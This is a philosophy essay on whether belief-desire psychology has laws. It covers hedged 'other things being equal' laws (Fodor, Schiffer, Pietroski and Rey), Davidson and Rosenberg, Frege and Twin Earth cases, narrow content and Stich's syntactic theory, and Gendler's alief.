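A realizer is a physical state that plays A's role in a particular creature, and C is called a completer. Let A be Sydney's wanting water and believing that the tap will provide it, and let B be her going to the tap. R is then some state of her neurons, which can't move her legs without help. The completer includes intact motor pathways, working muscles and whatever else must be in place. When Sydney has a stroke, the completer is missing, but the law requires only that there be a condition that *would* complete R, so it can still be true. The definition deals with the stroke by describing it in the vocabulary of the nervous system, where it belongs. (C had better not be sufficient for B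 by itself. Otherwise an electrode that walked Sydney to the kitchen would "complete" any state she happened to be in.)

Schiffer objected that some realizers may have no completer. Many different mechanisms could play the role of wanting water, and one of them might not lead to the action under any further condition. Because the definition requires a completer for every realizer, one such mechanism would make the law false, even if the law held for all the others.

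Fodor replied that the desire for water figures in a network of laws. Suppose Sydney's uncle has an odd brain state with no completer for going to the tap. If the state makes him notice drinks, complain of thirst and feel disappointed by an empty glass, then many other laws about wanting water hold for it. In that case it does realize the desire for water, and Fodor still counts the law about the tap as a law. If most of the other laws fail for it too, the state does not realize the desire, so the uncle is not a counterexample.

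This is a sensible way to treat the uncle, but it makes hedged laws too easy to defend. On Fischer Servi's formulation, the generalisation that people who want water hum the national anthem is true as long as it belongs to the network, because every realizer of the desire takes part in many other laws about wanting water and so passes Fodor's test. It presumably doesn't belong, because the network contains only laws. But then we need to know which generalisations are laws before we can apply the definition.

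Peter Mott argued in 1992 that Schiffer's definition is contradictory and that Fodor's is practically vacuous. He relied on three principles: that some further psychological state can override any psychological law, that a state can't tend, other things being equal, both to produce an action and to prevent it, and that whatever realizes a combined state realizes its parts. The contradiction can be reconstructed as follows:

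1. Thirst, with the belief about the tap, leads Sydney to the tap, other things being equal.
2. Thirst, with that belief and a strong wish not to wake the baby, leads her to stay seated, other things being equal.
3. Any brain state that realizes this larger combination also realizes the thirst and the belief about the tap. By the definition, it therefore has a completer for going to the tap.
4. So the larger combination also leads her to the tap, other things being equal, which conflicts with step 2.

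Fischer Servi doubts the principle behind step 3. She borrows Marvin Minsky's example of a sleepy child who resists sleep to go on building with blocks, then suddenly kicks the tower down. Another child kicks down a tower because he wants to build and also loves to see it fall. Both children might be in the same functional state of conflicting desires, but the state that realizes it in the second child might include nothing that realizes a wish to sleep. She also doubts that every psychological law has a psychological state that can override it, since perhaps only physical causes can stop a newborn who wants milk from searching for the breast.

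Her doubts weaken Mott's proof, but Sydney's case remains awkward. If Sydney wants water and also wants to let the baby sleep, it is hard to believe that nothing in her brain realizes the desire for water. A more natural response would be to exclude completers that work by suppressing her concern for the baby, on the grounds that such interference isn't normal. But "normal" here means much the same as "other things being equal", the phrase the definition was meant to explain.

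The account also needs a boundary between a realizer and its completer, and the practical syllogism doesn't supply one. If the realizer of Sydney's desire includes everything needed for the desire to make her act, it needs no completer, and a stroke that stops her from acting also stops her from wanting water. That seems wrong, because she may lie there longing for a drink. If the realizer is only a small patch of neural activity, almost anything could follow from it in suitable surroundings, so the existence of a completer for going to the tap is little evidence of what the patch does. The boundary has to fall somewhere between these extremes.

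### Explaining the exceptions independently

In 1995, Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey defended hedged laws without searching for completers. Roughly, they require that whenever A occurs without B, some independent factor explains the failure, meaning one that also explains something else. This rules out excuses invented only to save the law. A stroke passes the test because it explains Sydney's slurred speech as well as her staying on the sofa.

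Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, object that the requirement admits spurious laws, such as the "law" that spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why and also explains other facts about the sphere. The "law" therefore meets the requirement, although being spherical has nothing to do with conducting electricity. Fischer Servi gives a psychological counterpart: depression leads to cancer, other things being equal. If some protein prevents a depressed person from getting cancer and also explains something about their blood vessels, this "law" meets the requirement whether or not depression contributes to cancer.

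One could require that A and the interfering factor explain the failure only together. This would exclude the sphere, because its molecular structure explains the lack of conduction by itself. But as Fischer Servi notes, it would also exclude strokes, because a stroke explains a person's failure to act without reference to their beliefs and desires. So the exceptions that psychology can't describe are also the ones that make it hard to tell a hedged law from an empty one.

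A more promising way to separate the cases is to change A and see whether B changes. If we hammer a copper ball into a cube, it still conducts electricity. If we give Sydney a glass of water before she gets up, she loses her reason to go to the tap, and if we convince her that the water company has cut off the supply, she probably looks elsewhere. Rescorla (2018) defends a general view of this sort in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*. On this view, psychology explains an outcome by specifying how it would have differed if an intervention had altered various factors, including psychological states. We can know how such changes would affect what Sydney does without a complete list of what might stop her from going to the tap.

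Psychologists may have little need for such laws. In *The Myth of Psychological Laws*, a discussion on the Philosophy of Brains website, one contributor reports that K. H. Teigen searched more than 1.4 million psychology abstracts from 1900 to 1999 and found 3,093 citations of "law", or about 22 per 10,000. The best-known examples were old, from Weber's law of 1834 to Stevens's power law of 1957, and none of those listed connects beliefs and desires with action. Another contributor fairly objects that the count measures what psychologists call their theories, which may still be laws. Even so, if psychology explains mainly by mechanisms, as several contributors think, belief has a better chance of being a kind in Boyd's sense than in Fodor's.

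### Whether decision theory supplies the law

Some of the exceptions seem to arise because the law is stated too crudely. Decision theory replaces wanting with degrees of value, called utilities, and believing with probabilities. It then ranks options by expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose water has a utility of 10 for Sydney, getting up has a utility of −4, and she thinks there is a 90% chance that the tap works. Going to the tap then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. She should go if staying on the sofa has a utility of 0, but stay if seeing the end of the film has a utility of 6, so a stronger competing desire is no longer an exception to the rule. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) quotes David Lewis, who called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense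 theory of persons". If he was right, the practical syllogism could be a rough version of a better law.

Christopher Gauker disagrees, arguing in *The belief-desire law* (2005) that there is no such law and that decision theory doesn't provide one. In *Belief Attribution as Indirect Communication* (2020), he argues that the literature has no clear account of how beliefs and desires might generate actions, and that principles of rationality do not generate a choice from them. The toy belief-box mechanism illustrates the lack of a clear account, since it had no way to choose between conflicting desires.

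Sydney's numbers illustrate the second. They show which option is best from her point of view, but not that she will take it. If we add that people take the best option, other things being equal, we again need a hedge that covers distraction and strokes. The calculation also takes her options as given, so it doesn't predict whether she will think of the juice in the fridge. If the kitchen and bathroom taps are equally good, it doesn't predict which one she will use.

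The 2021 paper on decision theory defends a behavioural interpretation of preference and extends the argument to utility and probability. If "Sydney prefers staying" means only that she would choose to stay, her preference can't be the inner cause that a psychological law needs.

The best reply to Gauker is that a law of action doesn't have to pick out a single action every time. The law could be that Sydney is more likely to get up if she wants the water more, or is more confident that the tap will supply it. Such a law would be weaker than Lewis's description suggests, but it would still connect beliefs and desires to behaviour in a testable way. Gauker proposes that attributing a belief is a form of indirect communication, but he then has to explain why knowing what Sydney wants and thinks helps people predict what she does.

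### Davidson on rationality

Davidson denies that there are strict psychological laws because of how we attribute beliefs. Suppose Sydney says that the tap isn't working, then puts a glass under it and turns it on. We would sooner suppose that she was joking, or is checking whether the water has come back, than that she believes the tap is broken and also expects it to fill her glass. According to Davidson, we have to make such choices all the time, because we can't understand someone as having beliefs and desires unless we find them largely rational.

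Physics has no such requirement. Nobody revises a measurement of how fast Sydney's neurons fire because it would be irrational for them to fire at that rate. Davidson concluded that psychological and physical descriptions must meet different standards, so no strict law could connect them. He also concluded that there could be no strict laws within psychology, because events outside the mind, such as strokes, affect it.

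*How the Ceteris Paribus Laws of Physics Lie* describes Davidson's contrast between two sorts of generalisation. We can refine some generalisations indefinitely "by adding further provisos and conditions stated in the same general vocabulary". For example, if a trolley accelerates too slowly, we add friction, which is another force. We can't refine intentional generalisations, those about beliefs and desires, in this way, because we have to leave psychology to account for Sydney's stroke.

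One reply is that other special sciences have the same problem. An earthquake can close a market, for example, but economics has no laws about earthquakes. Earman and Roberts think this defence should not be extended to fundamental physics, whose laws they take to have no hedges, but Fodor needed only the comparison with economics. He could accept that psychology cannot have strict laws and reply that it does not need them.

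This reply doesn't address the point about rationality. Critics of that point have cited evidence that people reason badly, and also delusions, since we still attribute beliefs to people whose beliefs make little sense together. Davidson required only that people be rational for the most part, so these cases don't refute him, but they leave room for discovering how beliefs actually interact. A standard for attributing a property can also coexist with laws about that property. There are laws about weight, for example, even though we wouldn't accept a procedure as weighing things if it ranked one bag heavier than a second, the second heavier than a third, and the third heavier than the first.

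### Rosenberg's charge of circularity

MacKay recounts in *The Incredibility of Rejecting Belief-Desire-Action Explanations* that Davidson's argument convinced the philosopher of science Alexander Rosenberg, who used its conclusion, along with some ideas from sociobiology, to explain what he saw as the persistent failures of the social sciences.

Rosenberg argued that explanations by belief and desire are circular. To find out what Sydney believes, we watch what she does, assume she wants something, and use the practical syllogism to work out which belief would have led her to do it. To find out what she wants, we assume a belief and work backwards from her action in the same way. If she stays on the sofa, we can decide that she thinks the tap is broken, or that she wasn't thirsty. Some combination of belief and desire will always fit what she does, so her behaviour can't count against the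 law.

Asking Sydney doesn't avoid the circularity, because speaking is also an action. We take her words as evidence only because we assume that she wants to tell us the truth and believes that these words will do so.

*Functional Explanations* sets out a related argument that reasons and actions are connected by meaning. If having certain beliefs and desires entails acting in a certain way, we don't need a law to get from one to the other. And if causes and effects are only contingently connected, as Hume held, the beliefs and desires don't cause the action either. But Sydney has the belief and the desire and, because of her stroke, doesn't act, so there is no such entailment. A conceptual connection can also be compatible with a causal one. The sun causes sunburn, even though a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it.

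The best reply to Rosenberg begins with evidence that doesn't depend on the practical syllogism, such as how long Sydney has gone without fluids and whether she read the notice about the water supply. Rosenberg could answer that we learned how thirst and reading affect people partly by interpreting their behaviour. That is true, but measurements in physics also rely on laws. We can use Newton's second law to calculate a trolley's mass from the force on it and its acceleration, then check the result by using that mass to predict its acceleration under a different force.

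We can treat beliefs the same way. Suppose Sydney walks past a jug in the fridge and drinks from the tap. She may think the jug is empty, or she may know it is full and prefer tap water. Later she wants to water a plant, and doesn't care which water it gets. If she thinks the jug is empty, she should go to the tap again, and if she knows it is full, she might as well use the jug. The belief we attributed to explain one action now helps to predict another, in combination with a different desire. (Experimenters can also design tests that assume no particular utility function, an approach that researchers have used on language models.)

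A defender of the law could still invent a new desire to explain the plant episode, and another to explain whatever Sydney did next. But if we had to change our account of her beliefs and desires after every action, the law would no longer help us predict anything, which would be a good reason to give it up.

*Folk psychology as science* describes a long-standing debate over whether generalisations like the practical syllogism are empirical laws or partly define beliefs and desires. Fodor took the practical syllogism to be an empirical law, but his answer to Schiffer moves him some way towards the other view, because it means that a state that broke most of the laws about wanting water wouldn't count as wanting water. Rosenberg would see this as confirming the circle. But even if the network of laws defines the desire for water, the definition can't guarantee that Sydney, or anything else,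 has a state that fits it.

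## Oedipus, Twin Earth and the content that sorts mental states

To apply the practical syllogism, we have to decide when a desire and a belief concern the same outcome. The simplest proposal is to go by reference, so that two states have the same content if they attribute the same properties to the same people and things. Philosophers call this broad content, because it depends partly on the world outside the thinker. The story of Oedipus and the Twin Earth thought experiment have persuaded many of them that psychology needs another kind of content, either instead of broad content or in addition to it.

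### Oedipus

Oedipus wants never to marry his mother, yet he seeks to marry Jocasta, who is his mother, because he doesn't know who she is. If we sort his states by what they refer to, the law goes wrong as follows:

1. Oedipus wants not to marry his mother.
2. He believes that turning his mother down will prevent the marriage.
3. His mother is Jocasta. So, going by reference, he wants not to marry Jocasta, and he believes that turning Jocasta down will prevent the marriage.
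4. The law predicts that, other things being equal, he will try to turn Jocasta down.
5. He marries her.

The problem arises at step 3, where "Jocasta" replaces "his mother" in the description of what Oedipus wants and believes. If we sort mental states by reference, the replacement is allowed, because both expressions refer to the same woman. If we instead distinguish his thinking of her as his mother from his thinking of her as Jocasta, his horror of incest gives us no prediction about Jocasta, and his separate desire to marry her correctly predicts that he will court her.

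The law allows the stronger of two conflicting desires to win, but that doesn't explain Oedipus's behavior. He doesn't weigh his desire to marry Jocasta against his desire not to marry his mother, as Sydney weighs her thirst against waking the baby. He would presumably give up the marriage at once if he learned who Jocasta was, so the desire that loses is, by any ordinary measure, the stronger one.

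A more technical reply is that "his mother" brings in the property of being a mother, so the contents differ even if we individuate them by reference. An example with two names for the same person avoids this problem. In *Frege Cases and Bad Psychological Laws*, Almotahari and Gray (2020) describe Fred, who wants to be in the good favour of his elderly neighbour, Samuel Clemens. If a friend persuades Fred that Clemens is vain, he writes Clemens a flattering letter. If he hears instead that Mark Twain is vain, he writes nothing, because he doesn't know that Twain is Clemens.

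Philosophers call these Frege cases, after Gottlob Frege, who distinguished what a term refers to from its sense, the way it presents what it refers to. Carruthers, in *Content for psychology*, gives the example of someone who rationally believes that Venus has set but denies that the Evening Star has, although they are the same planet. If content were only reference, some discoveries would also become trivial. When Oedipus learned that Jocasta was his mother, he would have learned only that Jocasta was Jocasta, which should not have surprised him.

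### Twin Earth

In 1975 Hilary Putnam described a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and it quenches thirst. Suppose Sydney has a twin there who matches her in every internal respect. (Human bodies contain a lot of water, so an exact duplicate is strictly impossible, but Putnam had another version about aluminium and molybdenum that avoids the difficulty.)

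The twin's word "water" refers to XYZ. If each woman believes what she would express by saying "Water is H₂O", Sydney's belief is true and her twin's is false, so the two beliefs differ in broad content. Yet when they are thirsty, both women get up and turn on the tap.

One generalisation is that thirsty people who believe they are thirsty tend to seek water. If we sort mental states by reference, this generalisation leaves out Sydney's twin, who has never had a thought about water. We would need a separate generalisation about XYZ for her, and another for anyone on a third planet with a third liquid. The explanations would be alike in every other way, which suggests that one law should cover them all.

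Twin Earth is a less serious problem than Oedipus for sorting mental states by reference. The practical syllogism has a variable where "water" would go, and it is true of both women. Each wants the liquid that her thoughts are about, and each believes that turning on the tap will get her some. Sorting by reference splits in two only the laws that mention a particular content, whereas in Oedipus's case it leads the general law to a false prediction.

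A defender of broad content can also deny that the twins act alike, since Sydney drinks water and her twin drinks XYZ. Carruthers objects that chemistry would then settle questions of psychology, which is a possible view but an awkward one. If water had turned out to be H₂O in England and XYZ in Australia, then on this view two women reaching for a glass of water, one in each country, would have been doing different things for different reasons long before anyone knew about the chemistry.

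Everyday judgement does not clearly favour either side. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, prefers examples set on Earth because people without philosophical training often have no clear view about Twin Earth. In one, American and British greengrocers use "chicory" and "endive" the opposite way round. John in America and Robin in England know almost nothing about either vegetable, but each has heard that "chicory" is bitter, and each declines a chicory salad. Most of the people Stich asked felt torn about whether John and Robin have the same belief, but leaned towards saying that they don't. So common-sense judgements about whether two people share a belief depend partly on reference, even where reference makes no difference to what people do.

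### Thinking of someone as oneself

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares two beliefs he might have: "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over." Both attribute the same danger to the same man, but only the first is sure to make him jump, because he might have forgotten who he is and think he is Napoleon. If you and Block each think "I am in danger of being run over", your beliefs are about different people, and one could be true and the other false, but you will both look at the traffic and jump aside.

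Stich borrows a similar case from the philosopher John Perry. A bear attacks a man, who curls into a ball and keeps still, as experts advise. An onlooker runs for help. Both believe, of the same man, that a bear is attacking him, but only the man himself would express this belief using the word "I".

The practical syllogism always involves beliefs of this sort. Suppose Sydney, thirsty in a shop, sees herself on a security monitor, standing beside a drinking fountain, but doesn't recognise herself. She believes that if the woman on the monitor pressed the button, that woman would have water. If we sort beliefs by what they refer to, this is the belief that if Sydney pressed the button, Sydney would have water, which is what Sydney wants. But she doesn't press the button, because she hasn't realised that there is a fountain next to *her*.

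### Broad content, narrow content and pairs

If reference doesn't sort mental states in the way the law requires, perhaps functional role does. Narrow content is content that depends only on what is inside the thinker, and the usual proposal is that it consists in functional role, traced no further than the thinker's skin. The table compares sorting by reference with sorting by functional role.

| Two thoughts | Same reference? | Same role in the head? | Same behaviour? |
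|---|---|---|---|
| Oedipus's thoughts of marrying Jocasta and of marrying his mother | yes | no | no |
| Block's "I am in danger" and his "Ned Block is in danger" | yes | no | not reliably |
| "I am in danger", thought by Block and by you | no | yes | yes |
| Sydney's thought about water and her twin's about XYZ | no | yes | yes, apart from the liquid |

In every row, behaviour goes with the state's functional role in the head. But beliefs are true or false, and a functional role by itself isn't. Two-factor theories therefore treat a state's content as a pair made up of what it refers to and its functional role. Two states have the same content only if both members match, so Sydney's thoughts differ in content from her twin's, and Oedipus's thoughts of "Jocasta" differ from his thoughts of "my mother". These differences needn't require separate laws, since a law can mention one member of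 the pair and ignore the other.

Block defends a theory of this kind. He counts only an inner symbol's part in reasoning and decision as its role and leaves out its other effects, just as the culinary role of herring includes only what affects human dining. For example, an inner arrow means "if" when someone who has "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal" tends to add "Felix is an animal" after adding "Felix is a cat", and tends to add "Felix is not a cat" after adding "Felix is not an animal".

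Block's main argument is that people with the same narrow content do the same things for the same reason. He imagines that he and his twin are each standing by a swimming pool with their trousers on fire. Each thinks "Water, thank God, puts out fires" and jumps in. The same explanation seems to cover both jumps. Narrow content also helps to determine what a thought is about, together with the thinker's surroundings. The word "I" picks out whoever is thinking, and if Block had grown up on Twin Earth with the same things going on in his head, his word "water" would have referred to XYZ.

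Block's argument from statistics is less convincing. Psychologists attribute differences between people to genes, environment and their interaction. If half the passengers on a tour bus come from Earth and half from Twin Earth, with no relevant differences in their genes or in the stimulation that has reached their bodies, only those from Earth will have beliefs about water. Block argues that if these beliefs are psychological differences between the passengers, something has produced them without affecting anyone's body, which would be a kind of action at a distance. But a woman can become a widow because of a death on another continent, before the news reaches her, and that isn't mysterious. The example shows that having beliefs about water, as opposed to XYZ, isn't the sort of difference psychologists look for with these statistical methods.

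Carruthers also has an argument for narrow content that doesn't rely on Twin Earth. Someone sees a cat, thinks "That cat is dangerous" and kicks out at it. Someone else hallucinates a cat and does the same. On some broad theories, the second person has no thought of this kind, because there is no cat for it to be about. A defender of these theories can say that the second person acts on a more general belief, such as that there is a dangerous cat in the room, but it would be odd if the conscious thought "*That* cat is dangerous" played no part.

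Block concedes that broad content is sometimes more useful for prediction. If people tend to avoid wide open spaces however they think of them, we can predict that Fred will avoid Copley Square without knowing whether he thinks of it by name or as "that". Such regularities exist, but the practical syllogism isn't one of them.

### If every inference counts

Narrow content faces the same difficulty as classifying inner sentences by functional role. If every inference counts toward a belief's content, hardly any two people share a belief, because hardly any two make all the same inferences. Philosophers call this the holism objection, and Block raises it himself, with the example of one person who infers that tigers are dangerous and another who doesn't.

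The obvious remedy, counting only the inferences that define a term, leaves little to separate "cat" from "dog". Both terms support the inference to "animal", and the remedy excludes facts that aren't a matter of definition, such as that cats can purr.

Block proposes asking how similar two people's contents are instead of whether they are the same. He compares this with the way decision theory replaced believing and not believing with degrees of belief. His proposal would suit Sydney and her flatmate, whose beliefs about tap water are similar enough to support the same prediction. But Block has no way of measuring the similarity. If we say that your symbol for tigers resembles mine because both lead to "animal", we assume that your symbol for animals matches mine, and its role also differs from person to person. Aydede suspects that we could only compare whole systems of belief, if we could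 compare them at all.

Fodor's early account of narrow content made no use of roles, largely because he feared holism. He treated a narrow content as a function from contexts to truth conditions. Sydney and her twin share the function that gives "H₂O is wet" on Earth and "XYZ is wet" on Twin Earth. This deals with Twin Earth, but Carruthers argues that it fails in Frege cases. Someone watching a singer without knowing that he is Pavarotti might believe "That man is fat" and doubt "Pavarotti is fat". In a context where both thoughts are causally connected to Pavarotti, both are true if and only if Pavarotti is fat, so on Carruthers's reading Fodor's account doesn't separate them.

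### Mrs T

Stich has an example in which a belief seems to disappear because the beliefs around it have gone. Mrs T, who worked for his family when he was a child, followed politics closely as a young woman and was deeply shocked by the murder of President William McKinley in 1901. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. Some weeks before her death, when someone asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still answer that he was assassinated. But she didn't remember whether he was alive or dead, and she couldn't say what an assassination was, whether it kills people, or what dying is.

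Nearly everyone Stich asked said she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. But suppose, as he does for the sake of argument, that the illness erased other sentences from her memory and left this one in place. A state's functional role includes what it *would* do in combination with other states. If she regained the belief that people who are assassinated die, the remaining sentence would lead her to conclude that McKinley is dead, just as it would have fifty years earlier. Its role is unchanged, so on a functional account she still believes that McKinley was assassinated.

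A functionalist could answer that Mrs T has lost more than stored sentences. If inferring "dead" from "assassinated" is part of the role that gives "assassinated" its content, and she can no longer make that inference, then the role has changed and she no longer has the belief, as common sense says. This seems a better description of her condition than Stich's. But this answer requires us to say which inferences a person must be able to make to have the concept, and the holism objection made that very hard.

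The case also bears on the practical syllogism. Mrs T's state would help her if she wanted to give the right answer in a quiz, but it wouldn't lead her to McKinley's grave if she wanted to lay flowers on the graves of dead presidents. A state that combines with so few desires is at best a marginal case of belief. It also has no obvious point in her decline at which it stopped being a belief, which is awkward for anyone who expects the belief that McKinley was assassinated to be a kind with sharp boundaries.

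### Laws that mention only syntax

Stich's own response was to remove content from scientific psychology. Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, restates an argument he first gave in 1978. Psychological explanations should mention only properties that exact physical duplicates share. Ordinary content isn't such a property, as Twin Earth shows. So psychological explanations should not mention it. The syntactic theory of mind, which he set out in 1983, is meant to show that they don't need to. A theory of this kind has three parts:

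1. The psychologist specifies a set of abstract sentences, with a formal structure like that of formulas in logic.
2. For each person, the psychologist supposes that some mapping assigns these sentences to types of brain state. The mapping can differ from person to person.
3. The laws describe how the brain states cause one another, using only the formal relations among the sentences assigned to them.

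The toy belief box suggests a syntactic version of the practical syllogism, in which a desire state assigned to *F*, together with a belief state assigned to *if G, then F*, tends to cause the state assigned to *G* that controls movement. This law handles Oedipus because his thoughts of Jocasta and of his mother are assigned to different sentences, and it handles the twins because their thoughts are assigned to the same sentences. It classifies Mrs T's state as unchanged, but that doesn't trouble Stich, who isn't trying to preserve the ordinary notion of belief.

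Stich argues that narrow content of Fodor's kind would be too coarse for such a psychology. If someone she trusted told Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, that there was a fat cat in the room, she would believe it, and so would a sighted person. By ordinary standards they share a belief. But seeing or hearing a cat could cause the sighted person's state and never Keller's, so their syntactic types differ, at least if links to stimulation count. (Stich calls syntax "fat" when they do and "skinny" when they don't.)

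The example also counts against him. If Keller and a sighted friend both want the cat out, and both believe that opening the door will let it out, both will open the door. A psychology that needed separate laws for them would miss what they have in common. Aydede (1998) points out in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism* that Stich's complaint about content-based psychologies was that they miss generalisations about people who differ from us, such as those with perceptual handicaps.

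Aydede's main objection is that the syntactic theory inherits the holism problem. We need a way to determine when a state of your brain and a state of mine correspond to the same sentence, say #water is wet#. We can't determine this from their physical properties, and Stich doesn't allow us to appeal to their meaning. That leaves their functional roles, which differ between people for the same reasons that caused problems for narrow content. The notation makes this easy to miss, because when we write #water is wet#, we use our knowledge of what the English words mean to pick out an inner sentence that we seem to identify by its form.

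Stich could reply that a law with variables requires inner sentences to match only within each person's head. But to use the law to predict what Sydney's flatmate will do, we have to know which of the flatmate's inner sentences is about the tap, and it is hard to say which without mentioning taps.

Aydede concludes that if cognition is computational, the laws of psychology have to mention content. He argues by elimination, since neither physical properties nor functional roles can match mental states across people. The argument's weak point is that he finds no account of content that can match them either.

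### Treating Oedipus as an exception

Fodor later gave up narrow content. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, describe his book *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) as an attempt to reconcile the computational model of the mind with the view that content is nothing more than causal or lawful relations between the mind and the world. Fodor suggests there that the practical syllogism may be true even when its contents are sorted by reference. Like any law of a special science, it holds only when other things are equal, and they aren't equal for Oedipus, who doesn't know that Jocasta is his mother.

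Fodor needed an independent reason to set Oedipus aside, since otherwise doing so would just be an excuse. As Aydede and Robbins (2001) reconstruct it in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?*, his reason was the principle that having all the relevant information would not normally lead people to act differently. He argued that any psychology of belief and desire must include this principle, because otherwise the normal success of rational action would be an accident.

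Aydede and Robbins reply that the principle is either too weak or too strong. If "normally" means "usually", Oedipus satisfies the principle, because he usually knows who people are. If it means that the laws don't apply to someone whenever they don't know a relevant fact, the principle excludes him, but Aydede and Robbins find Fodor's argument for this stricter principle invalid. The stricter principle also seems to exclude too much. Suppose Sydney goes to the tap without knowing that the water company has cut off the supply. She would act differently if she knew, but the practical syllogism still explains what she does, because it concerns what people try to do, whether or not their beliefs are true.

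Almotahari and Gray have revived Fodor's strategy with a narrower exception. They call two representations of the same thing *coordinated* if the thinker's mind directly treats them as being about one thing, as when the same name occurs in both. Fred's belief about Twain and his desire about Clemens are not coordinated, so on Almotahari and Gray's view he meets the conditions of the broad law in a psychologically unusual way. They argue that his failure to write a letter doesn't refute the law, just as an albino raven, which has unusual genetics, doesn't refute the claim that ravens are black, other things being equal. They also appeal to an idea of Stephen Yablo's, roughly that laws shouldn't include more detail than the explanation needs.

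The comparison with ravens is fair up to a point, but Oedipus's case is more than a breakdown. Carruthers points out that Oedipus puts out his eyes because he has realised that Jocasta is his mother. This is an ordinary explanation by belief, but a broad psychology can't give it. If reference fixes content, his new belief is just the belief that Jocasta is Jocasta, which he had all along. Fodor could say that Oedipus has acquired a new inner sentence with the old content. Carruthers thinks this misses what horrifies Oedipus, which is that he has committed incest.

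A simpler repair would be to write coordination into the law, so that it applies only when the desire and the belief are coordinated. Oedipus's desire not to marry his mother isn't coordinated with any belief about turning Jocasta down, so the law no longer makes the false prediction. Coordination is a relation between states within one person, so the law doesn't require matching inner symbols across people, and reference can be used to group people together. *The Language of Thought*, a review of Susan Schneider's book, describes a proposal that divides these roles in a similar way. She classifies inner symbols by their total computational role, which two people are unlikely to share, and gives them broad content through their relations to what they refer to.

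This seems the most promising way to keep both the law and shared beliefs. Almotahari and Gray would resist it, because they think coordination is part of the mechanism underlying the law. The proposal also has to explain why, in Aydede's example, people feel safer when they believe that Superman is nearby but not when they believe that Clark Kent is. Perhaps, in each person, the belief that Superman is nearby is coordinated with a belief that he rescues people. But coordination alone doesn't explain what is special about "I". Sydney can recognise the woman on the monitor as the one who came into the shop before her friend without realising that she herself is that woman. Almotahari and Gray allow that thoughts about oneself may be a separate problem for broad content.

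### Whether content causes anything

If mental processes respond only to the form of inner sentences, the content of those sentences, or what they are about, may seem to make no difference to what anyone does. Fodor worries, in a passage Aydede quotes, that content would then have no place in psychological explanation and that our attachment to it would be "merely sentimental".

We can test this by changing one factor at a time. If Sydney had grown up on Twin Earth, with everything in her head the same but her thoughts about different things, her arm would move in the same way. If we instead keep the reference the same and change the form, as when Oedipus starts to think of Jocasta as his mother, his behaviour changes. Bodily movements therefore seem to depend on form rather than broad content.

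Broad content doesn't help much in explaining which liquid Sydney drinks. If we moved her to Twin Earth tonight, her thoughts would still be about H₂O, since that is the liquid she has always dealt with, but she would drink XYZ, because that is what comes out of the tap there. Block compares broad content with hitting someone. A hit requires somebody else's nose to be in the way, but the puncher contributes only the movement of a fist. Similarly, he thinks, narrow content is what the thinker contributes to broad content, and it can cause behaviour without action at a distance.

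The case for broad content is better when we consider many people together. A vending machine responds to a coin's diameter and weight and cannot detect its value. But two pounds will get you a bottle of water from machines with quite different mechanisms, whether you pay with coins, a note or a card, and a list of diameters and weights would not capture this regularity. The machines behave alike because people built them so that their responses to physical form would correspond to the money's value. Learning may do something similar for Sydney and her flatmate. Their brains may use different inner sentences, but each sentence came to make its owner go to the tap because taps had supplied water in the past.

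If that is right, content explains why certain forms have the effects they do, and why people whose inner sentences differ in form still act alike. It does not act as a further force alongside the form. Whether this makes content a cause depends on what we require of causes, but content has the same sort of relevance as the value of money in economics. This relevance depends on a history that has kept form and content correlated. Without such a history, a system could have all the right forms, but we would not have this kind of reason to say that they were about water.

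## Fear on a glass walkway and whether human belief is one kind

A walkway with a glass floor extends over the Grand Canyon, and visitors can see the drop beneath their shoes. In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler used it as an example of a conflict between what people say and how they react. Visitors say the walkway is safe and pay to go out on it, but some of them tremble once there. Suppose Sydney is one of them, and she also grips the rail and shuffles. The difficulty concerns her attitude, because unlike Oedipus she isn't confused about what her thoughts refer to. If believing is a single kind of state, either she is in that state towards the content *that the walkway is safe* or she isn't. Her words suggest that she is, but her grip on the rail suggests that she isn't.

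Sydney's trembling alone shows little about what she believes. The practical syllogism concerns what people try to do, and nobody tries to tremble. Gripping the rail is better evidence, because someone who wanted not to fall and believed the floor might break would do it. Perhaps Sydney thinks there is a small chance of that. But the drive to the canyon may well have been riskier, and she walked to the car normally.

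Gendler holds that Sydney believes the walkway is safe but is also in a different kind of state, an *alief*. *The Belief Illusion* (Jenson 2015) reports that she defines an alief, roughly, as an inborn or habitual tendency to respond in a particular way to how something appears. On her view, people are conscious of their beliefs and revise them in response to evidence, but neither is usually true of aliefs. The sight of the drop sets off Sydney's fear and her urge to get back to solid ground, whatever she knows about the strength of the glass.

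Jenson thinks Gendler overstates this contrast. In a 1975 experiment by Ross and colleagues, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some of them, chosen at random, that they had got 24 out of 25 right, and others that they had got only 10. They later admitted that the scores were made up, but the participants given high scores still thought they were better than others at the task. So people can keep conscious beliefs after losing the evidence for them. Jenson also cites research by Stewart and Payne in which people weakened their automatic stereotypes by practising particular habits of thought. That example fits Gendler's view better than he allows, since practice isn't evidence. Sydney might also stop trembling after ten trips along the walkway, but it would be odd to say that the trips had persuaded her.

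He also argues that if aliefs explain what people do, they should be called beliefs more than the states Gendler gives that name, because explaining behaviour is what beliefs are for. This seems wrong in the walkway case. Sydney's belief that the glass will hold explains why she bought a ticket, walked out and told her friend to follow. Her alief explains how she walks, but if it alone controlled her behaviour, she would not have stepped onto the glass.

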